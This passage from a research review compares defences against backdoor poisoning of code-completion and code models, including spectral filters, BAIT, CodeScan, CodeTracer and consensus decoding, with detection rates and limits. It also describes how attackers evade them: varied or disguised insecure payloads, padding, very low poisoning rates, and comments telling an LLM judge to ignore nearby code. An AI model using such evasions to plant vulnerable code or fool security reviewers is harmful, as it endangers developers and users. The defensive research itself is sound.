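NPV doesn't always predict which attack will survive, either. With 5% of the data poisoned and 15% removed, the best settings left 0.17% poison for identical trigger code and 0.33% for renamed identifiers. The attack with identical code still succeeded 28% of the time and the one with renamed identifiers never did, evidently because some triggers need fewer examples than others.

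Both measures require knowing which examples are poisoned. Researchers can use them to compare filters without retraining a model each time, but a defender who could calculate them would not need the filter.

### Choosing a setting for an unknown attack

The same problem affects the best settings in the study. Le and colleagues found them by trying all 28 settings and measuring attack success, which requires knowing the attacker's trigger and intended output. The best of 28 results will also tend to look better than a default, partly by luck.

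Following the general advice about k gives a fairer estimate of what a defender could expect. At 5% poison, k = 3 left an average attack success rate of 39% with CodeT5 and 58% with CodeBERT. At 10%, the best k on average was 2, and it left more than 70% with either model. These rates are lower than the 100% that the default often left, but far higher than the 4.29% of the best case.

Even this advice depends on the poisoning rate. The researchers suggest estimating it from the model's score on test data that contains the same share of poison, since a suspiciously high score would indicate a high rate. With varied trigger code, the BLEU score, which measures overlap with reference text, rose from 17.5 for a clean model to 18.0 at 1% poison, 21.5 at 5% and 25.6 at 10%.

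Almost all of this increase comes from the fixed output. If a tenth of the test examples have the attacker's sentence as their reference and the model reproduces it perfectly, those examples score 100 and raise the average from about 17.3 to 25.6. At 0.025% poison, the same effect would add about 0.02 points, too little to notice. A defender who sees no increase would assume a low poisoning rate and choose a large k. That is probably right for a realistic code corpus, but the defender still couldn't tell from the score whether the corpus contains any poison.

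A defender could also run one filter with a small k and another with a large k, then remove everything that either one flags. At these removal shares, that could delete up to 30% of the data. Removing 10% or 15% did little harm in the study. With the best settings, the BLEU score on clean test data fell by about one point at most. So a cautious defender might accept losing a lot of data, provided that the filter finds the poison.

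Adjusting k, the number of singular vectors, does not always make spectral signatures work. *Towards Generalized and Stealthy Watermarking for Generative Code Models* (2025) tested the method on backdoors that data owners plant in their data to show later that someone trained on it. The study used CodeT5 and tried one to five singular vectors. In every setting, fewer than 30% of the examples the filter flagged were watermarked.

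For summaries from one of the two datasets, the figure was 4.4% to 8.5% when 5% of the data was marked, and 15.4% to 20.2% when 15% was. A random selection would have done about as well. CodeT5 had learned the study's own watermark almost perfectly, so a weak backdoor doesn't explain the result. Le and colleagues also recommend small values of k at such high rates. A different representation might have worked better, but adjusting k alone was not enough.

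The larger gap in the evidence is that neither study tested code completion. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi left it to future work, and Le and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to code generation. In both studies, the attacker made the trigger by adding or renaming something in the input, while a completion attack usually relies on code that developers already write. Le and colleagues also paired every trigger with the same sentence, so their poisoned examples shared an output even though the data had no labels.

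## The view that the repeated insecure output can replace the label

The attacker's fixed sentence in the experiments of Le and colleagues partly served as a label, because all the poisoned examples shared it. Someone attacking code completion similarly wants the model to keep suggesting the same insecure code. On this view, that code is the backdoored generator's target, and a defender can search for it directly instead of looking for odd training files.

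A label helps the defender of a classifier because it groups the poisoned examples and, in most attacks, doesn't match their content. A repeated insecure output can also group poisoned examples. But insecure code is still valid code, so the defender needs some other sign that the output is malicious. Methods that rely on repeated output differ mainly in where they find that sign.

### Reconstructing the target from its first token

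BAIT, Shen and colleagues' scanner, examines a trained language model using a side effect of next-token training. A model that learns to answer a trigger with a fixed sequence also learns the order of the tokens in that sequence. Given the opening tokens, the model tends to continue the sequence even when the prompt contains no trigger.

Suppose that the attacker's sequence occurs only in poisoned examples. Any context that contains its opening words then almost certainly comes from one of them, so the attacker's next word is the best prediction. Shen and colleagues express this as a lower bound. Let the target have m tokens and the vocabulary |V|. Let α be the average probability that the model gives the whole target on poisoned training examples, and β the average probability of the correct response on clean ones. Q(t) is the average probability of the target's token number t when an arbitrary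 prompt is followed by the t − 1 tokens before it. For t from 2 to m, approximately,

Q(t) ≥ εα^(2t/m) / [εα^((t−1)/m) + (1 − ε)(1 − β^(1/m))/(|V| − 1)].

The last term in the denominator accounts for clean text that happens to match the target. It is tiny because a chance match requires one particular token out of the whole vocabulary. With α = 0.8, β = 0.15, m = 10 and a 1% poisoning rate, the bound is at least 0.78 at every step. At the 0.025% rate from Gao and colleagues, it would fall only to 0.76 for a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens. The poisoning rate greatly affects a spectral filter, but it hardly affects this bound as long as the model has learned the backdoor and the clean data never contain the target.

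The bound doesn't cover the first token, so the defender has to try every token in the vocabulary. But each first token leads to a single continuation, so a seven-token target takes 32,000 searches instead of 32,000⁷. The scan works as follows:

1. Append a candidate first token to each of 20 harmless prompts.
2. Average the model's next-token probabilities over the 20 prompts and compute the entropy of the result. Entropy is high when many tokens are about equally likely.
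3. If the entropy is high, give up on this candidate. If it is low, append the most likely token. If it is in between, try each of the top few tokens and keep the one after which the model is most confident about what comes next.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the sequence ends or reaches a maximum length, then score it by the average probability of its tokens.
5. Call the model backdoored if the best score from any first token is above a threshold.

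Looking one token ahead in step 3 compensates for the small number of prompts. In one backdoored LLaMA2-7B model, the target began with "We have." Averaged over 20 prompts, the probability after "We" was 0.17 for "have" and 0.26 for "are." A search that always took the most likely token therefore produced a harmless sentence about hiring a web developer. With 300 prompts, the estimate for "have" settled at 0.68.

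Shen and colleagues tested BAIT on 153 language models and six kinds of attack. BAIT averaged a ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for trigger inversion. It also came first in one round of TrojAI, a long-running competition in backdoor detection, with a perfect score.

Here the reconstructed sequence replaces the label. The defender needs a few clean prompts and access to the model's next-token probabilities, but doesn't have to know the trigger, the target or the training data. The method assumes that the target is largely fixed and that ordinary text doesn't contain it.

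That is reasonable for an unusual slogan, but much less so for code. Suppose a payload starts with a common function call that appears in 200 clean files as well as the 20 poisoned ones. By simple counting, the attacker's continuation follows that call only about 9% of the time, far below the bound. A one-token payload, such as `MODE_ECB` in a tokenizer that doesn't split it, is an even worse fit because it has no second token to predict.

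### Searching for recurring vulnerable code

Yan and colleagues found both false positives and false negatives when they ran BAIT on code models. After the token `month`, a model listed the months of the year in nearly the same way whatever the prompt, which looks like a planted target. A real payload that opened a file could use a different file name each time, so its wording looked too varied to be a target.

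They also gave BAIT the correct first token for each of 84 poisoned models with about 7 billion parameters, and it reconstructed the payload in only 36. The high-scoring successes came almost entirely from the attack with the longest payload, which the attacker had disguised to escape detection by GPT-4. Long, peculiar code is unlikely to occur in clean files, so this result is consistent with the bound, and disguising a payload can make it easier to reconstruct.

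CodeScan, their own scanner, also tries one first token after another, but it compares the structure of the code instead of its wording. Each of the 20 clean prompts for a vulnerability type stops just before the programmer would make the relevant security choice. For each type on the defender's list, CodeScan does the following:

1. It appends a candidate token to the 20 prompts and has the model write up to 60 tokens after each.
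2. It turns each line into a syntax tree and replaces names, constants and function arguments with placeholders. Two lines that differ only in a file name then look the same.
3. It groups the outputs by structure, one line at a time. It follows a group that has more than five outputs and at least twice as many as the next largest. If no group is that dominant but the outputs aren't too scattered, it follows the two largest.
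4. It builds one representative snippet by majority vote on each part of the code, including the arguments that step 2 replaced.
5. It asks a language model, GPT-5 mini, whether the snippet has the vulnerability in question. A yes means that the scanned model is poisoned, and a no sends the scanner on to the next token.

The majority vote is needed for payloads like the disabled certificate check, which depend on a single argument.

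Yan and colleagues scanned 84 poisoned models and 27 clean ones, all based on CodeLlama, Qwen2.5-Coder or StarCoder2. The payloads involved unsafe web templates, disabled certificate checks, and servers that accept connections on every network interface. Each scan could take up to six hours.

The researchers compared CodeScan with three alternatives. The first was BAIT, and the second was BAIT followed by the security question from step 5. The third skipped the structural comparison, gave GPT-5 mini all 20 outputs for every token, and asked whether they shared a vulnerable pattern. The counts in the table are derived from the published rates.

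| Method | Right payload found, of 84 poisoned models | False alarms, of 27 clean models | Average time per poisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAIT | 8 | 19 | 4.5 hours |
| BAIT and security question | 18 | 0 | 5.3 hours |
| Security question without structural comparison | 77 | 3 | 2.9 hours |
| CodeScan | 81 | 2 | 1 hour |

CodeScan also flagged the other three poisoned models, but for the wrong code. The paper counts these as false positives instead of misses, so its reported recall is 100%. Two of the three cases involved TROJANPUZZLE, an attack in which the payload includes a word from the trigger. The scanner's prompts contained no trigger, so the recovered code lacked that word and was invalid.

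CodeScan also found the right payload in all six larger models tested, which had 14 to 34 billion parameters.

GPT-5 mini did almost as well without the structural comparison, so most of the detection seems to come from the list of vulnerability types and a language model that can recognize them. The comparison mainly saves time and money. For the certificate flaw, when both methods succeeded, CodeScan cost about 2 cents per model, compared with $2.68 without the comparison. Repetition may still help detection, because GPT-5 mini also searched for a pattern shared by the 20 outputs. Testing a version that judged each output separately would have shown how much repetition adds.

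The list thus replaces the label. The defender must know which flaws to look for and have suitable prompts for each. But CodeScan doesn't need the training data, the model's internal activations or even its token probabilities.

An attacker might use so little poison that the payload doesn't recur often enough for a scanner to detect. Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan against this on CodeLlama, with poisoning rates from about 0.2% to 5%, and gave it the payload's first token. It could recover the payload even when the attack rarely succeeded. But the lowest rate was equivalent to about 140 poisoned files among 80,000. Gao and colleagues used only 20 in most of their attacks, and it is unknown whether CodeScan would work with so few.

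### Tracing a reported completion to its source

A scanner can show that a model is poisoned without showing which files poisoned it. CodeTracer, the method of Gao and colleagues, finds the files, but it needs an example of the bad behavior to start from. A developer reports a prompt and the insecure code that the model suggested, and the company that fine-tuned the model then searches its training data in three stages:

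1. A language model, GPT-4.1 by default, writes a "fingerprint" of the incident. This is a structured description that includes the type of flaw, a plain account of why the code is unsafe, other ways of writing it, and the insecure snippet itself.
2. CodeTracer splits every training file into functions and uses UniXcoder, a model pre-trained on code, to turn each function and the reported snippet into vectors. A file's score is the similarity between the snippet and the file's closest function. The 500 files with the highest scores go on to the next stage.
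3. The language model compares each of these files with the fingerprint and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behavior. CodeTracer flags the files for which the answer is yes.

Scoring each function separately avoids diluting the score by averaging over a whole file. The search uses only the insecure snippet, because the fingerprint's explanations are prose and would make the comparison with code less accurate.

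The tests used CodeGen, with 80,000 clean files and 20 poisoned ones. TROJANPUZZLE used 140 poisoned files because it makes seven versions of each. The tests covered eight attacks and the same three vulnerabilities that Yan and colleagues used. Some attacks used plain payloads, some hid them in comments, and others disguised them to get past code scanners or language models. CodeTracer missed at most 3% of the poisoned files in each of the 24 combinations of attack and vulnerability. Attack success rates ranged from 17% to 89% before the flagged files were removed, and were 3% or less afterward.

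Gao and colleagues compared CodeTracer with ten other methods for tracing a bad output to its source, several of which came from other settings, such as finding false documents in a search collection. The ten methods did much worse, missing between 17% and 100% of the poisoned files.

For the web template flaw, the researchers also tried methods that search for poisoned files without an incident report. Two methods that cluster the model's representations missed 55% to 91% of the poisoned files, depending on the attack. CodeTracer has an advantage in this comparison because it starts with a copy of the payload.

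It also flagged 25 to 72 clean files in each combination. With 20 poisoned files, its precision was 22% to 44%, so a reviewer would have to read two to five files for every poisoned one. This is manageable, and deleting all the flagged files would remove less than 0.1% of the clean data. A search took 47 seconds and cost 33 cents per incident.

CodeTracer missed at most 2% of the poison, even among 8 million clean files. The paper reports a false positive rate of 0.00 for that test. The method can flag at most the 500 files that reach the last stage, far fewer than the tens of thousands of false positives that could round to 0.00.

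A variant of CodeTracer that replaced the language model's judgment in the last stage with k-means clustering on the similarity scores missed 40% to 85% of the poisoned files. The vectors were useful for choosing 500 candidates, but they didn't separate poisoned files from clean ones, even when the defender had the payload. Most of the separation came from the language model's judgment of what the code does.

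CodeTracer uses the reported incident in place of the label. The defender doesn't need a list of vulnerability types or any information about the attacker, but still needs the fine-tuning data. Someone must also have noticed the insecure suggestion, so the method can help only after the model has produced the payload for a user.

The report also has to be genuine, because an attacker could invent an incident to make the company delete someone else's good code. Gao and colleagues therefore suggest that a person review reports first.

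A payload recovered by CodeScan could serve as the incident for CodeTracer, which would then find the responsible files before any developer accepted the code. This combination seems promising for flaws on the scanner's list, but neither group reports testing it.

### Suppressing the payload as the model writes

A defender can also try to block the payload without identifying it. In *Semantic Consensus Decoding*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) do this for a model that writes Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, from a description of what the circuit should do. They argue that attackers will usually put the trigger in wording that doesn't affect the circuit's function, such as a request for clean or secure code.

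A small language model first shortens the description to its functional requirements. At each step, the code model then scores the possible next tokens twice, once with the full description and once with the shortened one. The combined scores are

s = s_short + e^(−cD) (s_full − s_short),

where D is the root-mean-square difference between the two sets of scores, and c controls how quickly the full description loses influence as they diverge. If the two sets agree, the model writes almost as usual. If they differ a lot, it mostly follows the shortened description.

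With c = 1.5, this reduced the average attack success rate from about 90% to under 3% on two sets of chip design tasks. The experiments covered three attacks and three code models. On average, the share of designs that passed their functional tests was about the same as for clean models or higher.

Yang and colleagues also derive a limit on how strongly any trigger can push the model toward its payload. Their proof assumes that D is about as large as the push, but D is an average over the whole vocabulary. If a trigger raised the score of a single token by 10 in a vocabulary of 32,000, D would be only 0.06, and the defense would leave 92% of the push in place. The experiments are therefore better evidence for the method than the theorem is.

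The defense needs a version of the input without the trigger, but it doesn't need a cluster of poisoned examples, a list of flaws or an incident. That version may be easy to produce when the trigger is a comment, as in the main tests of Gao and colleagues. But when the trigger is working code, such as the line that sets up encryption, the defender can't remove it without changing the task.

Yang and colleagues accept that a trigger in the functional requirements could survive. They tried an extreme version that replaced the shortened description with only the circuit's name and its list of inputs and outputs. It stopped every attack in the test at c = 1.5, but the share of working designs fell from 46% to 17%.

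### Payloads that vary

Changing variable or file names is enough to hinder BAIT, but CodeScan ignores such differences. To hinder CodeScan, an attacker has to write the same flaw in structurally different ways.

Yan and colleagues tested this by training one CodeLlama model on three forms of the web template payload. CodeScan found only two of them. It would still have flagged the model, but a defender who searched the training data for only those two forms could miss some of the poisoned examples.

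The variation also weakened the attack. With the trigger present, the first form appeared among the top five suggestions for eight of the test prompts, while the other two appeared for only two prompts each. So an attacker who spreads a fixed amount of poisoned data over more forms may make the attack somewhat harder to detect but less effective.

A payload can also have a stable structure that the language model fails to recognize as unsafe. Yan and colleagues used GPT-5 to disguise the template payload until GPT-5 models no longer identified the flaw correctly. They then gave CodeScan the first token and confirmed by hand that it had recovered the payload. The structural comparison therefore still worked, but without the manual check the scanner might have classified the model as clean. This result may somewhat understate CodeScan's performance, because the disguise was tested with an open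 question about vulnerabilities, while CodeScan uses a question about a specific one.

CodeTracer copes well with variation because its last stage compares what the code does. It missed 5% of the poisoned files when Gao and colleagues padded the malicious functions with irrelevant code to keep them out of the 500 candidates, and 2% when they added comments telling the language model to ignore the code nearby.

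### Flaws that are not on the list

CodeScan can find only the types of vulnerability that the defender has listed. Adding a type is easy if the defender can describe it and collect prompts. Yan and colleagues added two: access to files outside the intended folder and unsafe loading of stored data. CodeScan detected all six models they poisoned with these flaws.

However, scanning for a long list of flaws makes false alarms more likely. The two false alarms came from 27 scans of clean models, each for one type of flaw, a rate of 7.4%. If the risk were the same for every type and the errors were independent, a clean model scanned for 15 types would have a 68% chance of at least one false alarm. Two errors are too few for a precise estimate, and more scans might have raised false alarms without the six-hour limit. Still, a defender with a long list would need to check the recovered snippets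 before rejecting a model.

BAIT avoids the list, but on code it also flags harmless repetition. CodeTracer avoids it by waiting for an incident.

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues instead look for what the model has memorized. Their scanner first tries to make the model reproduce examples from its poisoned training data, then looks for the unusual output probabilities and attention patterns that appear when a trigger is in the input. It requires no prior knowledge of the trigger or the target. It may work less well when the trigger is an ordinary line of code, because that line also appears in many clean training files and the model may not respond to it as distinctively.

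### Insecure code that clean models also suggest

Repeated insecure output is evidence of poisoning only if clean models don't produce it too. Yan and colleagues ran into this problem with the network payload. Clean models often left the address blank, which made the code accept connections on every interface. This pattern is common in tutorials, but it has the same flaw the scanner was meant to detect.

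The researchers dealt with this by telling GPT-5 mini to ignore that pattern. This was safe because they had planted the payload themselves and knew it took a different form. A real defender wouldn't know the payload's form, and an attacker could choose the one the scanner ignores. Without that instruction, the false alarm rate for this flaw would presumably have been well above the reported one in nine.

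A related problem in the encryption example is that CodeScan could make a clean model look poisoned. The clean GPT-2 model of Schuster and colleagues gave ECB an average probability of 7.8%, so about 1 or 2 of 20 sampled completions would use it, too few for CodeScan to treat as a dominant pattern. But CodeScan also tries every token in the vocabulary as the start of the completion. If `MODE_ECB` were a single token, CodeScan itself would put the insecure choice into all 20 outputs, even for a clean model. This doesn't happen if the tokenizer splits the name and the first piece also starts secure modes such as `MODE_CBC`, because the model's predictions then determine the mode.

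A defender could compare the suspect model with a clean one and look for insecure code that only the suspect model repeats. This would require a clean model with similar training, which the defender often lacks. The comparison would also miss an attack that only makes an existing insecure pattern more common, unless the defender measured how often each model produced it.

CodeTracer's last stage also fails to separate planted code from honest mistakes, because it checks only whether a training file contains the reported flaw. Gao and colleagues limit their study to incidents that a backdoor caused. If a clean model made the same suggestion because programmers often write that code, the search would return their files, and the result wouldn't show that nobody had planted them.

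## Whether poisoned completion data leave a signal strong enough to filter on

Most measurements so far come from models that classify, name or summarize code. Few researchers have run representation filters on completion models, and the two most detailed studies got very different results. When Schuster and colleagues tested spectral signatures and activation clustering, both methods flagged a large part of the clean code. *Generalized Adversarial Code-Suggestions* (Rubel, Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) reports that spectral signatures caught most of the poison in nearly all of its attacks and flagged only about 1% of the clean files. The filter seems to have worked because the poisoned files were repeated, not because of the backdoor.

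### The test on GPT-2 and Pythia

Schuster and colleagues ran their poisoned models on clean and poisoned files and used the last hidden layer as the representation. For activation clustering, they used the original settings of ten components and two clusters. For spectral signatures, they used the single direction of greatest variance and flagged scores above a threshold.

The defender also had files from the attacker's own poisoning set, which a real defender would not have. The payloads were ECB encryption and the SSLv3 protocol. Untargeted attacks were meant to affect all users, while targeted attacks were meant to affect only the code of a chosen project or developer. Each cell below gives recall, then the false positive rate.

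| Model | Attack | Payload | Activation clustering | Spectral signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | ECB | 86.0% / 81.0% | 80.0% / 83.2% |
| GPT-2 | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 75.0% / 45.0% | 43.0% / 48.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | ECB | 92.3% / 41.2% | 82.7% / 89.8% |
| GPT-2 | Targeted | SSLv3 | 73.0% / 42.9% | 57.0% / 57.2% |
| Pythia | Untargeted | ECB | 100.0% / 87.5% | 39.0% / 54.8% |
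| Pythia | Untargeted | SSLv3 | 100.0% / 33.6% | 98.0% / 20.5% |
| Pythia | Targeted | ECB | 100.0% / 54.9% | 42.3% / 50.1% |
| Pythia | Targeted | SSLv3 | 99.7% / 44.5% | 100.0% / 17.8% |

Activation clustering has a higher recall than false positive rate in all eight cases, but the size of that gap is better evidence than its sign. Unless two clusters divide the poisoned and clean files in exactly the same proportions, one of them contains a larger share of the poisoned files than of the clean ones, and a defender who has the attacker's files can pick that cluster.

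The smallest gap is 5 points, for untargeted ECB on GPT-2. Recall is always a whole percentage in the untargeted rows and a multiple of a third of a percent in the targeted rows, which suggests that the tests used about 100 and 300 poisoned files, respectively. With 100 files, a recall of 86% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a 5-point gap could easily be due to chance. The other gaps, which range from 12.5 to 66 points, are too large to be due to chance, so the poisoned files differed from the clean ones in at least seven of the eight cases.

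Spectral signatures beat chance only for SSLv3 on Pythia. In the other six cases, recall is lower than the false positive rate. The gap is negligible in three of them, but it is 7 to 16 points for targeted ECB on GPT-2 and both ECB attacks on Pythia. Since the score measures distance from the average, the poisoned files in these last three cases were apparently closer to the average than the clean ones.

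Clustering and the spectral filter used the same kind of representation. For targeted ECB on GPT-2, clustering flagged 92% of the poisoned files and 41% of the clean ones, while the spectral filter did worse than chance. So the representations contained a difference between poisoned and clean files that did not show up along the direction of greatest variance. This supports the view that a poorly configured filter can miss a real signal.

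The spectral filter failed for ECB on GPT-2 even though the model ranked ECB first every time after the untargeted attack, so a weakly learned backdoor can't explain that failure. It might explain the filter's failure for ECB on Pythia, which hardly ever made ECB its top suggestion.

The targeted attacks also add text typical of the target to the poisoned files, which gives a detector another signal to find. For ECB, the clustering gap was much larger with targeting, at 51 points instead of 5 on GPT-2 and 45 instead of 12.5 on Pythia, as the missing-trigger explanation would predict. For SSLv3, however, the gap was 30 points either way on GPT-2, and on Pythia it was smaller with targeting, at 55 points instead of 66.

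It is also unclear whether the clusters reflect the backdoor or only the subject matter of the files. The attacker made the poisoned files by adding lines about encryption or secure connections to ordinary code. A cluster of files on those subjects would contain most of the poison, along with clean files that make the secure choice. Running the detectors on a model trained without poison would help distinguish the two explanations, but Schuster and colleagues don't report such a test.

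### What these rates would do to a corpus

Suppose a corpus has 100,000 files, of which 800 are poisoned. Most of the attacks by Schuster and colleagues used 800 files with the insecure payload. The table applies some of their rates to this corpus, assuming the rates stay the same and the defender deletes every flagged file.

| Detector and case | Clean files deleted | Poisoned files left | Precision | Poison share afterward |
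|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral, targeted SSLv3, Pythia | 17,700 | 0 | 4.3% | 0% |
| Clustering, untargeted SSLv3, Pythia | 33,300 | 0 | 2.3% | 0% |
| Clustering, targeted ECB, GPT-2 | 40,900 | 62 | 1.8% | 0.11% |
| Clustering, untargeted ECB, GPT-2 | 80,400 | 112 | 0.8% | 0.59% |
| Spectral, targeted ECB, GPT-2 | 89,100 | 138 | 0.7% | 1.35% |

In the best spectral case, the defender removes all the poison but loses more than a sixth of the clean code. Reviewing the flagged files instead of deleting them would mean reading about 23 files for each poisoned one. For half of the flagged files to be poisoned at full recall, the false positive rate would have to be 0.8%, and the best rate in the experiment was 22 times that.

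In the worst case, the filter removes nine tenths of the corpus and raises the share of poisoned files from 0.8% to about 1.35%. It leaves 138 poisoned files, while deleting the same number of files at random would have left about 82.

The 62 poisoned files that clustering missed in the third row could still be enough for an attack, since Gao and colleagues used only 20 in most of theirs. In their corpus, the best spectral filter would delete about 14,200 clean files to catch 20 poisoned ones, a precision of 0.14%.

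A filter this weak could still narrow a search. In the best case, it cuts the files to inspect from 100,000 to about 18,500 without losing any poison. But the defender wouldn't know whether the filter had worked that well on their corpus, and inspecting every file may be affordable anyway. Gao and colleagues paid 33 cents to have a language model read 500 files, and at that rate reading all 100,000 would cost about $66. However, their tool, CodeTracer, compares the files with a reported incident, which is easier than searching for insecure code in general.

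### One threshold per case

The spectral results in this test come from a single threshold in each case, and those thresholds flagged between 18% and 90% of the clean files. The 1.5 rule of Tran and colleagues would remove only 1,200 of the 100,000 files, or 1.2%. Under that rule, a filter could flag 90% of the clean files only if more than half of the inspected files were poisoned.

In the best case, every poisoned file scored higher than 82% of the clean ones. If the poisoned files all scored near the top, a stricter threshold could have removed them while discarding few clean files, but if they scored just above the original threshold, even a slightly stricter one would have missed them all.

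In the worst case, about 17% of the poisoned files and 10% of the clean ones scored below the threshold. These percentages don't show how the files above it were ranked, so the highest scores could still have belonged mostly to poisoned files. The experiment therefore shows that the thresholds it tested were useless, but a different threshold might have worked.

### A much better result on CodeGen

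Rubel and colleagues fine-tuned the 350-million-parameter version of CodeGen on about 3 GB of Python code and report precision and recall at several thresholds. The nominal poisoning rate was 2%, but their precision and recall figures imply about 2.5%. Most of their attacks disguise part of the insecure code differently in each poisoned file, so a search for the finished payload finds nothing.

They averaged the last hidden layer over all the tokens in a file, then applied Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi's version of spectral signatures. They split files longer than the model's limit of 2,048 tokens into chunks and used the highest chunk score. The table gives results for the single direction of greatest variance.

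| Insecure code | Recall when removing 2% of the data | Precision | Data removed for 80% recall | Data removed for 100% recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| File access outside the intended folder | 58% | 73% | 3.0% | 6.4% |
| Weak password hashing | 64% | 80% | 2.5% | 9.0% |
| Unsafe loading of stored data | 62% | 78% | 2.6% | 85.5% |
| ECB encryption | 63% | 79% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| Disabled certificate check | 66% | 82% | 2.5% | 3.9% |
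| Unsafe web template | 59% | 75% | 2.9% | 14.0% |
| Code assembled from words in the prompt | 31% | 40% | 67.1% | 99.99% |

A filter that removes 2% of the data can catch at most 80% of the poison when 2.5% of the data is poisoned, so a recall of about 60% is quite good. Results were similar for three attacks with a simpler disguise. The filter missed most of the poison only for the last attack in the table, which has no fixed payload.

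For the nine attacks with a fixed payload, the false positive rate at 80% recall was between about 0.5% and 1.3%. In the corpus with 800 poisoned files among 100,000, those rates would give a precision of 34% to 58%, compared with 4.3% for Schuster and colleagues' best result.

A filter with 80% recall might still not stop the attack, because it would leave poison in about 0.5% of the data. Rubel and colleagues also tested the simpler attacks at a nominal poisoning rate of 0.2%, and the password-hashing attack still produced insecure code in 32% of completions with the trigger. Removing 15% of the data, as Le and colleagues did in some of their tests, would have caught all the poison in eight of the nine fixed-payload attacks.

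Recall and precision usually changed by only a point or two when the researchers used up to ten singular vectors instead of one. Ramakrishnan and Albarghouthi often got much higher recall from extra vectors, so their advice to use them doesn't seem to apply to every kind of poison.

### Copies rather than backdoors

The filter worked about as well on backdoors that the model had hardly learned. In the password-hashing and web template attacks in the table, only about 1% of triggered completions contained the insecure code, yet the filter caught 64% and 59% of the poisoned files. A method that detected the backdoor's effect on the model should have done worse on these two attacks.

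Averaging is another reason for doubt, because it should dilute a short payload in a long file but preserves what makes the whole file distinctive. For the attacks with a fixed payload, the researchers made the poisoned files from only 40 originals, copying each 210 times, mostly with slight changes. Copies of the same file have nearly the same average representation, whatever the payload.

Rubel and colleagues looked at individual scores and found that unaltered copies of the original files scored about as high as the poisoned copies. Some clean files containing the trigger, a license notice, scored very low. The filter therefore seemed to respond to repetition, not to the trigger or payload.

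In a test on a poisoned dataset with almost no near-duplicates, the filter caught only 1.6% of the poison when it removed 2% of the data, slightly less than random removal would catch. To catch 80% of the poison, the defender would have had to remove 86% of the data.

Some attacks depended on near-duplicates more than others. Without them, four of the six retested attacks still produced insecure code in 46% to 64% of triggered completions. The other two became much weaker.

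Perplexity results also suggest that the spectral filter was detecting memorized text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts a text, and it is usually low for text the model has memorized. Removing the 2% of the data with the lowest perplexity under the poisoned model caught 47% to 60% of the poison in the nine fixed-payload attacks. This was only somewhat worse than the spectral filter and required no representations. Without near-duplicates, recall fell to 1%.

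A defender can look for near-duplicates without training a model first. Many developers already remove them from code corpora, so the spectral filter may add little.

Poisoned completion data may still leave other traces. To avoid near-duplicates, Rubel and colleagues inserted the relevant functions into unrelated files, which could have changed how the model represented them. They also used only averages from the last hidden layer, and averaging could have hidden a difference at the payload. They acknowledge that another representation might work better, but point out that a defender who doesn't know the attack can't tell which one to choose.

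Copies are less likely to explain the clustering results on GPT-2 and Pythia. Schuster and colleagues used at most about three versions of each file, and they took the originals from the same repositories as the clean training data. Those results are better evidence that poisoned and clean files differ in some way, but the difference was too small to filter on and may have been in subject matter.

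### Signals outside the representations

Some of the disguised payloads contained random words, so the poisoned files might have unusually high perplexity under a clean model. Rubel and colleagues tested this with the CodeGen model before any poisoning. Removing the 2% of files with the highest perplexity caught at most about 3% of the poisoned files, and catching 80% of them would have required removing at least 48% of the data. The files had hundreds or thousands of tokens, so a few unusual ones barely changed a file's average.

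They also looked for sudden jumps in perplexity from one token to the next in the poisoned model. This avoids averaging, but it caught at most 12% of the poisoned data when they removed 2% of the dataset, evidently because ordinary code contains many surprising tokens too. KillBadCode adds up each token's effect over the whole dataset, which avoids this problem for a marker that recurs, but probably not for a word that changes from file to file.

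Known insecure code is much easier to find when the attacker doesn't disguise it. Rubel and colleagues checked seven payloads with Semgrep, adding their own rules where the standard ones were insufficient. For six of the payloads, the rules matched between 2,320 and 2,810 of 3,200 files, most of which contained the undisguised payload. After the attackers disguised the code, Semgrep matched no files in most cases and 80 in the others, and those 80 matches came from other code in the files. The strong signal in the undisguised files was the payload itself, and finding it required a rule for that payload.

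The size of a repository can also look suspicious. The data-poisoning attacks by Schuster and colleagues added at least 800 files, with about 180,000 lines of code on average. Only 1.5% of repositories had more or bigger files. But dropping every repository with over 180,000 lines would remove about 42% of the training code. The attacker could also spread the files over several repositories.

Schuster and colleagues found that general similarity to the intended victim's code did not help identify the poisoned files in targeted attacks. They checked five poisoning sets with MOSS, a tool for finding copied code. It matched an average of 42 lines between the victim's files and the attacker's, and 46 lines between the victim's files and a random sample of the same size. They expect that searching for text found only in the victim's code would work, but a defender would have to do this separately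 for every possible victim.

### Larger models and smaller amounts of poison

Tests on larger completion models are hard to find. Rubel and colleagues poisoned the 2-billion- and 6-billion-parameter versions of CodeGen, and some attacks worked well on both, but they ran the spectral filter only on the 350-million-parameter model. Le and colleagues tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but it summarized code rather than completing it. No test from 2025 or 2026 seems to measure spectral signatures on a completion model with billions of parameters.

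The closest recent evidence for completion comes from clustering tests by Gao and colleagues. The tests missed more than half of the poisoned files, but they also involved very little poisoned data.

*Backdoors in Code Summarizers* (2025), a study of models that describe code, likewise found spectral signatures ineffective at extremely low poisoning rates.

Rubel and colleagues tested their filter on a dataset with about 100 times the share of poisoned data in Gao and colleagues' standard corpus. The filter still did no better than chance once the copies were removed.

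## Whether success on other code tasks depends on a label or a fixed output

Researchers often group tasks under "code models" even though their outputs range from labels to generated code. A defect detector outputs one of two labels, a search model ranks existing code, a summarizer writes a sentence, and a repair model writes code. If backdoor detection fails on code completion because there is no target class, it should work best on defect detectors and get worse as the output becomes more open-ended. If it fails because the input has no visible trigger, the type of output should matter much less.

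### The same attacks on four tasks

The experiments by Sun and colleagues are the fairest test of the effect of output type, because they used the same five attacks, model (CodeBERT) and 1% poisoning rate on four tasks. For defect and clone detection, the attacker labeled every poisoned example "not defective" or "not a clone." For code search, the attacker targeted queries containing the word "file." For code repair, the attacker gave every poisoned example the same short malicious program as its supposed fix.

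The backdoors were strong on all four tasks, so weak backdoors can't explain why detection varied between tasks. Average attack success was at least 99% for defect detection, clone detection and repair. In code search, code with the trigger rose from about the middle of the results to the top 5%.

Activation clustering found the most poison on repair, which has no classes, and this counts against the missing-class view. The results for spectral signatures fit that view slightly better, since they did best on defect detection, which has labels. But they found almost nothing on clone detection, which also has labels.

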